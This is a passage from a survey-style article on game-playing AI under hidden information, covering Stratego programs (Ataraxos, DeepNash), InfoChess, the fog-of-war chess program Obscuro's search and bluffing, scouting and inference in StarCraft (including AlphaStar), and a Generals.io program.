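Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and 15 Dutch titles, by 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws, a score of 85 percent. They played over three weeks so that he could rest and prepare. Sokota and colleagues paid him $1,000, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw, and told him that the program wouldn't adapt to him. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered this a large handicap for Ataraxos, since Niemeijer could reuse any weakness he found. If the games were independent and the two sides evenly matched, Ataraxos would win at least 15 of the 16 decisive games about once in 3,900 matches. Anyone can replay all 20 games in AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*.

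Niemeijer is only one player, but Ataraxos also played informal games against visitors to the 2025 Stratego World Championship, winning 38 and losing two. Sokota and colleagues don't report how strong each opponent was.

Ataraxos used the same design for Barrage Stratego, in which each player has only eight pieces and luck and bluffing matter more. It played four series of 50 games each against two-time Barrage world champions.

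| Opponent and world ranking | Version of Ataraxos | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg, fourth | Move network alone | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| Sébastien Crot, third | Move network alone | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Pim Niemeijer, first | Move network alone | 26 | 21 | 3 |
| Pim Niemeijer, first | With search | 31 | 14 | 5 |

With search, the program scored 67 percent against Niemeijer, up from 55 percent without it, even though he had learned about its style and set-ups in the earlier series. Each series had only 50 games, so the difference could be luck. The results of all four series together are very unlikely to be luck, and they were the first in which a program outperformed top Barrage players.

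Training the classic version of Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. The set-up and move networks took a week on 16 H100s, and the belief network took four days on four H100s. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash cost between $3 million and $4.5 million to train, based on one of its creators' recollection of how long the training took. DeepNash played about 5.5 billion games in training, compared with about 160 million for Ataraxos.

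### How strong DeepNash was

DeepNash won 42 of its 50 ranked games on the website Gravon in April 2022. Perolat and colleagues say this earned it an all-time top-three ranking among human experts there. De Boer, who helped create DeepNash, expected it to do very well if it could enter the human world championship.

Sokota and colleagues dispute what the Gravon result means. By 2022 most strong players had left the site, and its final ranking for that year listed only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know they were facing a program or that its strategy was fixed, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses they could exploit repeatedly. People who play a single anonymous game online may not try their hardest.

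DeepNash faced a harder test in 2023 against visitors to that year's world championship. It won 19 games and lost 9, or 68 percent, but most of the highest-ranked players who faced it, including Niemeijer, beat it. With so few games, its true win rate against those visitors could have been anywhere from about half to four-fifths. The result is consistent with DeepNash being strong but weaker than the best humans. Sokota and colleagues have a stake in the comparison because they created the rival program, but the losses to top players are hard to reconcile with DeepNash's Gravon ranking.

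DeepNash and Ataraxos have never played each other. Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for a match and offered to build whatever it needed, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked. Older programs are too weak to show which of the two is stronger. DeepNash won more than 97 percent of its games against the best of them, and Ataraxos won 97 to 99 percent against each of five.

The closest comparison between DeepNash and Ataraxos comes from their world championship demonstrations, where DeepNash won 68 percent of its games in 2023 and Ataraxos won 95 percent in 2025. Their opponents differed, but Niemeijer beat DeepNash and then lost heavily to Ataraxos, which also suggests that Ataraxos is stronger. DeepMind has published code for its training method, so another team could in principle train a new DeepNash and have the two programs play each other. Based on the estimated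 cost of the original run, this training would be hundreds of times more expensive than training another Ataraxos.

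## Moves made in order to see: chess variants with hidden pieces

Stratego players often give up material to keep a secret, and the game's result doesn't show how much the secret was worth. InfoChess, which Murphy introduced in April 2026, has no captures, and players score only by working out where the enemy king is.

### A game about finding the king

InfoChess uses an ordinary chessboard with kings, rooks, bishops and pawns. Each king starts on one of four back-row squares, chosen at random. Every piece moves one square in any direction and sees the squares around it. Rooks also see along rows and columns, bishops also see along diagonals, and pawns block the enemy's view.

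On each turn, a player does three things:

1. Move a piece other than the king.
2. Move the king.
3. Divide a probability of 1 among the squares of the board, as a guess about the enemy king.

Each turn, the player scores the probability they assigned to the king's true square, and the game lasts 25 turns. Players do best by putting all the probability on the most likely square. If the chances are 50, 30 and 20 percent, reporting those chances scores 0.38 on average, while putting everything on the first square scores 0.5. Murphy chose this rule partly so that human players wouldn't have to fill in the whole board every turn.

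To choose moves, some of Murphy's programs use the expected information gain. If a move brings the king into view, no uncertainty is left. Otherwise, the player rules out the squares that are now visible and scales up the rest. If q is the probability that the king stays hidden,

expected gain = H(belief now) − q × H(belief if the king stays hidden)

Suppose a player thinks the opponent's king is on square A with probability 1/2, on B with probability 1/4, and on each of four other squares with probability 1/16. The entropy of this distribution is 2 bits. A bishop move would reveal A, and a pawn move would reveal two of the unlikely squares.

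| Move | Chance that the king stays hidden | Entropy left if it does | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop reveals A | 50% | 2.00 bits | 1.00 bit |
| Pawn reveals two unlikely squares | 87.5% | 1.52 bits | 0.67 bits |

The pawn move reveals more squares, but the bishop move reveals more about the king. After the bishop move, the player either sees the king or names B, and scores 0.75 on average. After the pawn move, the player either sees the king or names A, and scores 0.625.

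### See, guess, hide

Murphy wrote five simple agents and trained a sixth.

| Agent | How it moves its other pieces | How it moves its king |
|---|---|---|
| Random | At random | At random |
| VisMax | To reveal the most squares | At random |
| BeliefMax | To gain the most information about the king | At random |
| HidingVisMax | To reveal the most squares | To the square the enemy is least likely to see |
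| HidingBeliefMax | To gain the most information about the king | To the square the enemy is least likely to see |
| Trained agent | Learned | Learned |

BeliefMax and HidingBeliefMax get their beliefs about the enemy king from a small neural network. The hiding agents use the same network to estimate which squares the enemy can see.

Searching where the king probably was raised an agent's score, and hiding lowered its opponent's. HidingBeliefMax, which did both, was the strongest of the five hand-made agents. The trained agent beat them all, but BeliefMax, which doesn't hide, came closest. VisMax also did slightly better against the trained agent than HidingVisMax did. Murphy's explanation is that hiding made the kings less random, and the trained agent learned to exploit this. An opponent who knows that a king always goes to the darkest square can easily find it, just as a player who always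 bluffs with the same card is easy to read.

In poker, a bet changes the pot as well as the opponent's beliefs, and in Stratego, a capture removes a piece as well as revealing one. InfoChess lets Murphy measure looking and hiding separately, because looking affects a player's own score and hiding affects the opponent's. The separation isn't complete, since a single pawn move can reveal squares to its owner and block the opponent's view.

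The experiment is small, its hand-made agents look only one move ahead, and the trained agent practised against the same five agents it later beat. The belief network learned from 10,000 games between Random and VisMax agents, whose kings move at random, so its training data had no examples of a king trying to hide. Some of the benefit of hiding may therefore come from this gap in the network's training. The network's predictions also became less accurate late in games against the trained agent. Nobody has measured how exploitable any of the agents are.

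### Looking and moving at once

In fog-of-war chess, information is again a means to an end. The Danes Jens Bæk Nielsen and Torben Osted invented the game in 1989, and Chess.com listed 19,150 active players in April 2025. Because a player's view depends on where their pieces can move, every move changes what they see as well as what they threaten.

In reconnaissance blind chess, each turn has a separate sensing step before the move, and the opponent never learns what the player sensed, according to *Neural Network-based Information Set Weighting for Playing Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (2024). Markowitz, Gardner and Llorens (2018), in *On the Complexity of Reconnaissance Blind Chess*, point out that this secrecy greatly increases the number of possibilities a player must consider. In fog-of-war chess, by contrast, anyone who knows where the pieces are can work out what each side sees.

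Gehnen and Stannat (2026), in *Endgames in Fog of War Chess*, show how much harder it is for players to capture a king they can't see. They assume that White knows where Black's lone king starts but not where it goes afterwards. With a king and a queen, White can always win by searching the board in strips. White's king goes to a corner with the queen beside it, and they move along the edge with the king on the first row and the queen on the second. Black's king can't safely take the queen, because White's king would then capture Black's king. After the walk, Black's king can't be on either row, and White starts on the next strip.

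A king and rook can always beat a lone king in ordinary chess if their side moves first, but in the fog they can't guarantee a win. If Black's king starts on one of the 16 central squares and isn't under attack, White can sometimes drive it out, but can't tell which of several squares it has gone to. Whatever White does next, at least one of Black's possible moves leads to safety. White may still win often, because Black has to guess too. With a second rook, White can always force a win.

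### How Obscuro chooses a move

*Obscuro* is the fog-of-war chess program that Zhang and Sandholm built. It doesn't train on games beforehand. On each turn, it does the following:

1. **List every possible position.** The program keeps all the arrangements of pieces that fit what it has seen, usually no more than a million. Each turn, it updates the list with the moves the opponent could have made.
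2. **Take a sample.** A million positions are too many to analyse, so the program works with a few hundred. It starts with those left over from its last calculation and, if there are fewer than 256, adds others from the list at random.
3. **Build a small game.** The program joins these positions to the tree of moves it saved from the previous turn.
4. **Solve it.** A fast version of counterfactual regret minimization computes strategies for both sides.
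5. **Expand it.** The program adds further moves where the current strategies lead, and also tries some moves that they neglect. It repeats steps 4 and 5 until its time runs out.
6. **Move.** It chooses a move from its own strategy, with limits on how much it randomises.

With five seconds per move, Obscuro's search tree grows to about a million nodes and extends 10.7 half-moves ahead on average, where a half-move is one move by one player. In its matches against people, Obscuro ran on a desktop computer with a six-core processor.

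Where its search tree ends, Obscuro scores positions with Stockfish 14, an ordinary chess program that is given the whole board. Poker programs avoid this shortcut because the value of a hidden position depends on what each side believes. Zhang and Sandholm (2021), in *Subgame solving without common knowledge*, admit that the method is theoretically unsound, but argue that it does little harm in this game because a position's value depends mostly on which pieces are left, which both players know. Inside the tree, the pieces stay hidden, so the program can still plan bluffs.

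### Nine levels of "I think that you think"

The main difficulty is in step 3. A poker program starts its search from every state consistent with the players' common knowledge. In fog-of-war chess, there are far more of these states than either player considers possible.

A number game from the 2021 paper shows why. A computer secretly picks a number from 1 to 100. Alice learns which of the pairs 2–3, 4–5, 6–7 and so on it belongs to, and Bob learns which of the pairs 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and so on. (If the number is 1 or 100, Alice learns it exactly.)

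Suppose the number is 4. Alice thinks it is 4 or 5, and Bob thinks it is 3 or 4. If it were 5, Bob would think it was 5 or 6. If it were 6, Alice would think it was 6 or 7. The chain continues to 100. Both players know that the number isn't 50, and both know that the other knows. But "everyone knows that" can be repeated only 45 times before the statement becomes false. So it is not common knowledge that the number isn't 50, and a poker-style search would have to consider all 100 numbers, though each player thinks only two are possible.

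Zhang and Sandholm found the same kind of chain between two fog-of-war chess positions, each after two moves by both sides.

- In one, White has moved both knights, to c3 and h3, and Black has pushed pawns to g5 and d5.
- In the other, White has a knight on f3 and a pawn on h3, and Black has a pawn on e5 and the queen on h4.

A computer search showed that the shortest chain between the two positions has nine links. If the first position is the real one, the statement "everyone knows that the second is not the real one" remains true when "everyone knows" is repeated up to eight times, but is false at nine.

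Such chains can join enormous numbers of positions. In the locked-pawn position from the first section, neither side's arrangement is common knowledge, and each could be any of about 2×10⁹, so there are at least 4×10¹⁸ combinations. The program may be unable to determine whether a given position belongs to the set without listing much of it.

### Discarding remote possibilities

Obscuro never computes what is common knowledge. It keeps the positions that it thinks possible and adds those that the opponent might think possible if one of them were real. It discards the rest. In the number game, Alice would keep 4 and 5, add 3 and 6, and ignore the other 96 numbers. Zhang and Sandholm call this *knowledge-limited* search. It assumes that a position hardly matters if both players have ruled it out and know that the other has done so. (Their summary of the method describes a test with one more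 level of "knows", but this is the rule in their detailed account.)

Obscuro has to keep considering some positions it has already ruled out, because the opponent can't rule them out. In Kuhn poker, for example, a player holding the Jack knows she doesn't have the King, but she can't work out how often to bluff without considering how she would play a King. Earlier programs for such chess variants sometimes assumed that the opponent could see everything, an assumption under which bluffing can't work.

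Discarding positions can go wrong because the program solves a different small game each time, and the solutions may not fit together. Suppose Alice uses this rule to solve Kuhn poker afresh each time she is dealt a card. With the Jack, she ignores the deals in which Bob has the Jack. She concludes that she should bluff a third of the time, and that she would always bet if she had the King. This is part of an equilibrium if she calls two-thirds of Bob's bets when she has the Queen.

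But when Alice holds the Queen, she ignores the deals in which Bob has the Queen. In the remaining deals, she would have a King only when Bob has the Jack, so she would check the King to tempt him into bluffing. If she sometimes checks a King, Bob has less reason to bluff, so she concludes that calling with a third of her Queens is enough. When she holds the King, she again decides always to bet. Each decision is right for the smaller game she considered, but Bob can beat the combination by bluffing with every Jack after a check. He then wins 1/6 of a chip per hand, three times his equilibrium result.

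Zhang and Sandholm's 2021 program had another weakness. It re-optimised its play only in positions consistent with its own observations, and kept its old plan in the positions it had added to account for the opponent. Suppose Alice secretly learns a number from 1 to 100, then she and Bob each choose heads or tails, and Bob wins if they match. Alice's old plan is to play heads 52 percent of the time for every number, but she should play it 50 percent of the time. If she changes her play only for the number she has, the best correction is always to play tails, which lowers the overall figure to about 51.5 percent. But she makes the same correction whichever number she has, so she always plays tails, and Bob can win every time by doing the same. Obscuro avoids this problem by re-optimising its play in all the positions it keeps.

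The 2021 paper also gives conditions under which the older method is safe. One is that the player saves each new solution but uses it only in later games, so that the opponent's moves in the current game can't influence which parts of the strategy change. This is hard to do in a game with so many positions.

In practice the older method usually helped. Zhang and Sandholm applied it to deliberately flawed strategies in ten small games, and exploitability fell in nine. In Liar's Dice it fell from 0.181 to 0.125, on a scale where the best result is 1 and the worst is −1. It rose only in the number game, from 0.0013 to 0.0098.

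Newer evidence on larger games is mixed. In *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) let a trained network keep learning during play, either on every position that common knowledge allows or only on those the player thinks possible. Both versions beat the network without this extra training and the single-update search that Ataraxos uses. More computing time helped the common-knowledge version but seemed to hurt the other. Obscuro, which keeps more positions, improved with each doubling of time from a sixteenth of a second to 16 seconds per move, though its score against the version with half the time shrank from about 56 percent to 52 percent. Some of that gain probably comes from deeper chess calculation, so it doesn't show that the discarded positions are harmless.

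### Results

Obscuro scored 85.1 percent over 1,000 games against the 2021 program, with 834 wins, 33 draws and 133 losses. The 2021 program had lost 9–1 to Luis Chan, then the top-rated human at fast games. It often gained an advantage but lost it in the endgame by playing too pessimistically.

Obscuro next won 97 of 100 games against people with Chess.com ratings from 1450 to 2006. Zhang and Sandholm excluded 17 other games for reasons such as disconnections and opponents who lost on purpose. They invited the top-ranked player, rated 2318 in August 2024, to a 20-game match over two days, with a night to study the first ten games. Obscuro won 16–4. Between equal players, a result this lopsided in either direction would occur about once in 85 matches.

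To find out what made the program strong, Zhang and Sandholm played it against versions of itself with one feature removed or replaced, counting draws as half a win.

| What the weaker version lacked | Full program's score | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on randomising | 70.2% | 1,000 |
| Re-optimising its play in nearby positions | 58.0% | 1,000 |
| Letting only one side explore when adding moves | 53.3% | 10,000 |
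| Giving more weight to starting positions that seemed likely | 53.3% | 10,000 |
| Stockfish's evaluation, replaced by a count of material and visible squares | 81.9% | 1,000 |

Chess knowledge mattered most, but search was effective even without it. With only the simple count, the program still scored 55 percent against the 2021 program, which used Stockfish.

### Why it still has to be unpredictable

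Limiting randomness can help Obscuro even in a game where predictable players lose. Its strategies come from unfinished calculations, so a move with a small probability may be a mistake that the program hasn't yet ruled out. Obscuro randomizes among at most three moves, and only if its calculations suggest that it can do at least as well as it expected before the turn. Otherwise it plays its top choice. The 70.2 percent comes from games against a copy of the program that doesn't look for patterns, so an opponent who studied many of Obscuro's games might gain more from its predictability.

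The opening shows why Obscuro can't give up randomness altogether. Suppose White moves the c-pawn two squares and Black replies with the d-pawn, opening a diagonal from a4 to the black king. White usually brings out a knight to attack the d-pawn, but occasionally moves the queen to a4, where Black can't see it. No reply fully answers both threats, and by mixing the two moves White gains almost a pawn on average. In one game between two copies of Obscuro, Black ignored the diagonal and lost the king on White's third move. Zhang and Sandholm think such losses are probably part of good play, because a player who always guarded against the queen would give up too much elsewhere.

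In another of these games, White knew where all of Black's pieces were and captured on d6 with an unprotected bishop, although Black could recapture. But Black couldn't see White's queen, which might have been on d1, guarding the bishop from behind, so recapturing would have put Black's queen at risk. As in poker, the bluff works because White would sometimes make the same capture with the queen on d1.

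Obscuro also took a large gamble against the top-ranked human. It was losing, down a bishop or knight, and sent its queen from g8 through g1, a1 and a7 to a8 to hunt the enemy king, leaving its own king undefended. An opponent who had seen the queen coming could easily have stopped the attack or gone after the exposed king. The human didn't see the queen or the opportunity, and Obscuro won. The win doesn't prove that the gamble was sound, but Obscuro had less to lose by taking a risk because it was already behind.

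## Scouting and inference in StarCraft and other real-time games

In fog-of-war chess, a single move can both threaten a piece and reveal more of the board. In StarCraft, a player who wants to see the enemy base usually has to send a unit there, and the game continues while it travels. Early in a game, that unit is often a worker. It gathers no resources while it is away, the enemy tries to kill it, and what it saw starts to go out of date as soon as it leaves.

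### When to send a scout

Suppose the opponent is secretly preparing either an early attack or a fast economy, which would produce a stronger army later. The player can build defences or expand their own economy. The table shows the player's chances of winning, using invented numbers.

| | Opponent attacks early | Opponent builds a fast economy |
|---|---|---|
| Player defends | 70% | 40% |
| Player expands | 20% | 60% |

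Let p be the player's belief that an attack is coming. Without a scout, expanding wins with probability 0.6 − 0.4p and defending wins with probability 0.4 + 0.3p. The player should expand if p is below 2/7, or about 29 percent, and defend if it is higher.

A scout that always gets through lets the player choose the right reply each time and win with probability 0.6 + 0.1p. Suppose the income lost to scouting lowers the chance of winning by 3 percentage points. If the player would otherwise have expanded, scouting adds 0.5p to the chance of winning, which exceeds that loss when p is above 6 percent. If the player would otherwise have defended, it adds 0.2(1 − p), which exceeds the loss when p is below 85 percent. Scouting is therefore worthwhile when p is between 6 and 85 percent. It helps most at 29 percent, where expanding and defending would give the same chance of winning without a scout.

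Suppose the scout gets through only 60 percent of the time, and the player learns nothing if it dies. Scouting is then worthwhile over a smaller range, when the chance that the opponent is preparing an attack is between 10 and 75 percent. Suppose also that one in five opponents who are building an economy when the scout arrives switch to an attack after it leaves. A report of a fast economy then makes expanding only 6 points better than defending, 52 percent against 46. Scouting is now worthwhile only if the chance that the opponent is preparing an attack when the scout arrives is between 10 and 17 percent. Otherwise the player should skip scouting, expanding below that range and defending above it.

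The opponent also reacts to scouting. If nobody can scout, the opponent attacks in about 29 percent of games in equilibrium, and the player wins 49 percent. If the player has the reliable scout, the opponent attacks in only 6 percent of games. The player scouts in four games out of five, expands without scouting in the rest, and wins 58 percent. Nearly all of those scouts find no attack coming, but if the player stopped sending them and always expanded, the opponent would attack every time.

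Players seem to have settled on a particular time to scout. Hostetler, Dereszynski and colleagues (2012), in *Inferring Strategies from Limited Reconnaissance in Real-time Strategy Games*, examined 509 recorded games of the original StarCraft. Scouting peaked between roughly two and a half and four and a half minutes into the game, then fell to a low, steady level. They suggest that this period offers the best balance between the chance of getting a scout through and how much the player can learn from it.

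### Inferring a strategy from a few sightings

Hostetler and colleagues built a program that guesses what an opponent has from the little that a scout sees. It is a *dynamic Bayesian network*, a model that uses probabilities to link the hidden state at one moment to the hidden state at the next, and to what a player observes. It divides the game into steps of 30 seconds and has three layers:

- **Strategy.** The opponent is in one of 30 hidden states and may change state at each step.
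- **Units.** Each state has its own probabilities of producing each type of unit or building. The number the opponent has is whatever survived from the previous step plus whatever is new.
- **Sightings.** The number a player sees depends on how many exist and on the scouting effort, which is the share of the opponent's main base and likely second base that the player saw during that step.

The program learned these probabilities from the recorded games, all between Protoss and Terran players, and then tried to infer what the Protoss player had from what the Terran player saw. It tracked random samples of strategies and computed the unit counts exactly for each one.

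Measuring scouting effort lets the program learn from what a scout fails to see. Suppose a player thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the opponent has a Robotics Facility, a building that unlocks several advanced machines. In the recorded games, players saw this building 37 percent of the time when it existed. If a scout doesn't see one, the chance falls to 0.63 / (0.63 + 1), or 39 percent. Players saw a related building, the Robotics Support Bay, only 18 percent of the time, so not seeing one lowers a 50 percent chance only to 45 percent.

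The program also accounts for clustering among units and buildings. Suppose an opponent has four Gateways, the buildings that train basic soldiers, and a scout has an even chance of seeing each one. If their positions were independent, the scout would miss all four 6 percent of the time. With the clustering that Hostetler and colleagues measured for Gateways, it would miss them all 37 percent of the time. Seeing no Gateways is therefore much weaker evidence of their absence than it first appears.

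In one game that Hostetler and colleagues analyzed, the Protoss player was preparing to fly a Reaver, a slow but powerful unit, behind enemy lines to kill workers. After about three minutes, a scout saw a Robotics Facility. Their program assigned a higher probability to an Observatory, the usual next building, than to a Support Bay. At about five minutes, a scout saw the Support Bay, which is only useful for making Reavers, and the program's estimated probability of a Reaver rose sharply. The Reaver was in production about 30 seconds later. The researchers chose this game partly because its scouting was unusually effective.

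Once scouting began, Hostetler and colleagues' program estimated the size of the opponent's army better than a simple method based on average counts. It did worse at estimating the number of workers, because nearly everyone builds them at the same rate. It also does not account for how much time has passed, so it often predicted units too early. Hostetler and colleagues tested it only on recordings of openings, so it is unknown whether it would help a game-playing program win.

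### Lifting the fog

Synnaeve, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Forward Modeling for Partial Observation Strategy Games*, tested that directly with a program called a defogger. It divides the map into a grid of at most 16 by 16 squares and predicts how many units of each type are in each square now or will be up to 30 seconds later. Like the belief networks for Hanabi and Stratego, it is a neural network trained on games whose hidden state was available afterwards, in this case about 59,000 games between people.

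Most StarCraft programs assume that a hidden unit is still where they last saw it. Synnaeve and colleagues compared the defogger, a model that predicts hidden units, with several rules of this kind. They used a score from 0 to 1 that falls if a program misses units or predicts units that aren't there. The defogger scored 0.47 when predicting hidden units five seconds ahead, and the best rule scored 0.27.

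They then gave the predictions to their own StarCraft program without changing its hand-written rules. The program could use the predictions to move its army, to decide what to build, or both. For comparison, a cheating version received the true positions, rounded to the centre of each square. Each version played 1,820 games against strong programs written by other people. With ordinary vision, the program won 61 percent of its games. The table shows its win rate with extra information.

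| Extra information | Used to move the army | Used to decide what to build | Used for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positions | 57% | 66% | 72% |
| Prediction of the present | 57% | 62% | 59% |
| Prediction 5 seconds ahead | 61% | 66% | 61% |
| Prediction 30 seconds ahead | 50% | 59% | 49% |

The five-second prediction helped the program choose what to build as much as the true game state did. Each version played 1,820 games, so a five-point gain is about three times the standard error and unlikely to be luck.

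The predictions never helped the program move its army, and Synnaeve and colleagues think this was because the errors kept changing. If the defogger underestimates the enemy, the army attacks, and if it then overestimates the enemy, the army retreats, losing units each time without achieving anything. Errors in a building plan tend to even out over time. Even the true positions made the program play worse when only the army used them, perhaps because Synnaeve and colleagues had tuned the rules for ordinary vision. For the same reason, a program designed for full sight would probably gain more from it than the 11 points this one did.

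Another experiment by the same research group found that a program may not need a separate prediction of the enemy's hidden units. In *High-Level Strategy Selection under Partial Observability in StarCraft*, Gehring, Ju and colleagues (2018) trained a network to switch between 25 ready-made strategies during a game, based on what it had seen so far. Switching raised the program's win rate against familiar opponents from 79 to 88 percent. Also training the network to predict hidden units made no clear difference. The network had its own memory, so it may already have been storing the information it needed to choose a strategy.

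In *Modular Architecture for StarCraft II with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2018) trained their program with the fog of war switched off. When they switched it back on for testing, the program followed fixed instructions to send slow flying units to set places on the map, so it never learned when scouting was worthwhile. A network predicted where the enemy was from what these units saw. The program won at least 87 percent of its games against one of StarCraft II's built-in opponents, whether the fog was on or off.

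### Memory instead of beliefs

AlphaStar is the StarCraft II program that DeepMind presented in 2019. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a single network that receives everything the player has observed and done since the start of the game, with no separate network for guessing what the fog hides. Part of the network is a long short-term memory (LSTM), which stores a set of numbers and updates them after each observation. These numbers can retain information about an enemy building after the scout that saw it has died. Training, not a programmer, determines what the memory keeps, and it favours whatever helps to win. According to *AI and Wargaming* (2020), AlphaStar does no search during play.

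AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players, which put it above 84 percent of them. It then trained in a league of programs, some of which were trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones. A main program that never checked for early attacks would be easy to beat, so the league can penalize poor scouting even though nobody programmed scouting as a goal. Early in the league, risky surprise attacks were popular, including some with units that are invisible without a detector. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that these attacks faded as training went on. The finished program ranked above 99.8 percent of human players.

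OpenAI Five plays Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes fight on a map covered by fog. It also relies on an LSTM to remember what it has seen. According to Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, it trained without human games, playing against itself and a changing selection of its earlier versions, and received hand-designed rewards during the game as well as at the end. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0.

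### Grading moves with the opponent's view

AlphaStar never sees through the fog during a match, but Vinyals and colleagues used both players' observations in part of its training. During training, a second calculation called the *value function* uses these observations to estimate the chance of winning from each position. Moves that do better than the estimate become more likely, as in Ataraxos's training.

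In the scouting example, suppose the player has expanded and a quarter of opponents attack. A value function given only the player's side estimates a 50 percent chance of winning. One given both sides estimates 20 percent if an attack is coming and 60 percent if not. When the attack comes and the player loses, the result is 50 points below the first estimate but only 20 points below the second, which already accounted for the hidden attack. With the second function, the player's later moves therefore receive less blame for a loss they did little to cause.

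In a test of this feature, AlphaStar won 82 percent of its games on average when training used the opponent's view and 22 percent when it didn't. This was the largest effect in that group of tests, but the tests were much simpler than the full program, with one map, one pairing of factions, limited training, and opponents that didn't change. The result shows how much the opponent's view speeds up learning under those conditions. A version trained for much longer without it might close some of the gap.

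### Did AlphaStar see too much?

The first public version of AlphaStar won all ten of its games against two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. It could not see through the fog, but it received the details of every visible unit on the map at once. A person sees these details only where they point the camera, so they have to choose where to look even within the visible area, a kind of scouting that AlphaStar did not need to do.

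DeepMind argued that it made little difference that AlphaStar didn't have to move a camera. AlphaStar shifted its attention about 30 times a minute, much like the professionals, and a new version that had to move a camera was almost as strong on DeepMind's internal rating scale. MaNa beat a prototype of the camera version in public, but that prototype had trained for only seven days, and a single game is weak evidence in either direction. The internal ratings came from games between programs, so they don't show how a person would have coped with either version.

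The later version of AlphaStar, which ranked above 99.8 percent of players, had to use a camera and could not see some properties of enemy units outside its view. It also had tighter limits on how fast it could act. *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions* (Irpan, 2019) notes that it won some games against professionals and lost others. Because so much changed between the two versions, the results can't show how much the whole-map view helped the earlier one.

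### Did it scout well?

AlphaStar's rating reflects its scouting along with all its other skills, including the speed and precision with which it controls units. Irpan, a machine learning researcher, described a rough consensus that AlphaStar still had clear gaps in its knowledge of the game and won through very good mechanics. TLO, a co-author of the 2019 paper, was more impressed by its judgement, especially its sense of when to fight and when to pull back. Neither opinion is about scouting specifically, and a program can judge a battle well from the units it can already see.

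One of DeepMind's experiments fits the view that AlphaStar's strength lay in mechanics. When Vinyals and colleagues let the program act faster in training, it became weaker overall. They suggest that it may have refined its control of units instead of learning varied strategies.

AlphaStar's ranked games also did little to test its scouting. It played under anonymous accounts, so opponents couldn't study it and return with a strategy it regularly failed to notice. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games don't measure how exploitable it is under repeated play.

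### Finding a hidden general

Generals.io is a much simpler real-time game, which makes it easier to see how a program uses hidden information. Each player starts with one cell on a grid, the *general*, and loses if the opponent captures it. Armies move across the grid in half-second steps. Players see only the cells they own and the adjacent cells, so they must send armies out to see further, and an army sent to search the wrong place is not there to defend the general.

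Players can infer a lot from the public scoreboard, which shows each player's total army and number of cells. The general and each captured castle produce one soldier every two turns, while the player's other cells each produce one every 50 turns. If an opponent's army grows by three soldiers every two turns between those 50-turn increases, the opponent must hold two castles. An attacker loses 40 soldiers when taking a castle defended by 40, so a sudden drop of that size without a battle suggests that the opponent has just captured one. The totals also limit how large a hidden army can be. An opponent with 41 soldiers on 23 cells can have at most about 19 in one place, because each of the other 22 cells normally keeps at least one.

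In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, Straka and Schmid (2025) built a Generals.io program that uses extra maps as memory. The maps record the castles and generals it has found, the cells it has explored, and the cells it knows the opponent has seen, which is a simple record of the opponent's scouting. But they didn't record how large an enemy army had been or how long ago the program had seen it, so a sighting of 30 soldiers looked the same after five turns as after 200. The program reached the top 25 players but won only about a tenth of its games against the top five.

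Its successor, by Straka and colleagues, stores the size of the last enemy army seen on each cell and the time since that sighting. The time is on a logarithmic scale, so the difference between one turn and ten counts for more than the difference between 101 and 110. The program also receives the opponent's scoreboard totals for the last 512 turns. According to *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (2026), the team chose hand-made memory over a learned one like AlphaStar's mainly to save computing time. Straka expects that a learned memory, or an explicit belief about the enemy's army and general, would make the program stronger.

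The program learned only by playing against its current self, with a reward for winning and a penalty for losing. At first, neither side could find the other's general by chance, so training began with the two generals two to six cells apart. The distance grew to between 17 and 28 cells as the program improved.

Straka and colleagues found that one component of the program's network seems to track the hidden general, although nobody taught the program to do this. The component's attention tends to focus near the general's true position. They checked this over 2,048 games, with the map divided into 64 blocks.

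| Stage of the game | Attention peaks on the correct block | Attention peaks on it or a neighbouring block |
|---|---|---|
| Before meeting the enemy | 3% | 23% |
| After meeting the enemy, general still hidden | 32% | 79% |
| General found | 94% | 99% |
| Random guess | 1.6% | 12% |

In one game, the component's attention narrowed to a single area even though the Generals.io program had seen nothing new. Straka and colleagues suggest that the absence of an attack may have been the evidence, since an enemy based close by could already have arrived. Hostetler's program made similar inferences from failed sightings, but through rules its designers wrote. The attention pattern doesn't prove that the Generals.io program uses this estimate of the enemy's location to choose its moves. To test that, researchers would have to alter the component and see whether the program's play changes.

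Straka and Schmid's conference abstract, *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, reports that the program reached first place on a leaderboard of more than 5,000 players. Straka writes that it had won 199 games and lost 70 against the two highest-ranked humans, known as Mithraaaa and shimatetsu. By September 20, 2026, its record was 189–67 against Mithraaaa and 32–18 against shimatetsu. Unlike AlphaStar's opponents, both knew that they were playing a program, and Mithraaaa played it more than 250 times, which gave that player a real chance to find a blind spot in its scouting. Straka reports that the program later slipped to second place as other people built on its published code.

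It also won all 13 of its rated games against Human.exe, the best program with hand-written rules. Human.exe does keep an explicit belief about what the fog hides. It tracks several possible routes for enemy armies that enter the fog and uses the scoreboard to estimate where the general is, but this did not make up for its weaker play elsewhere.

### Predicting the next view

A program can also use a *world model*, a network trained to predict what the program will see after a particular move. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained one on about 50,000 short stretches of StarCraft II games. It takes the player's current view and a planned action and predicts the player's view five seconds later, whereas the defogger predicted what was behind the fog without using the player's plans.

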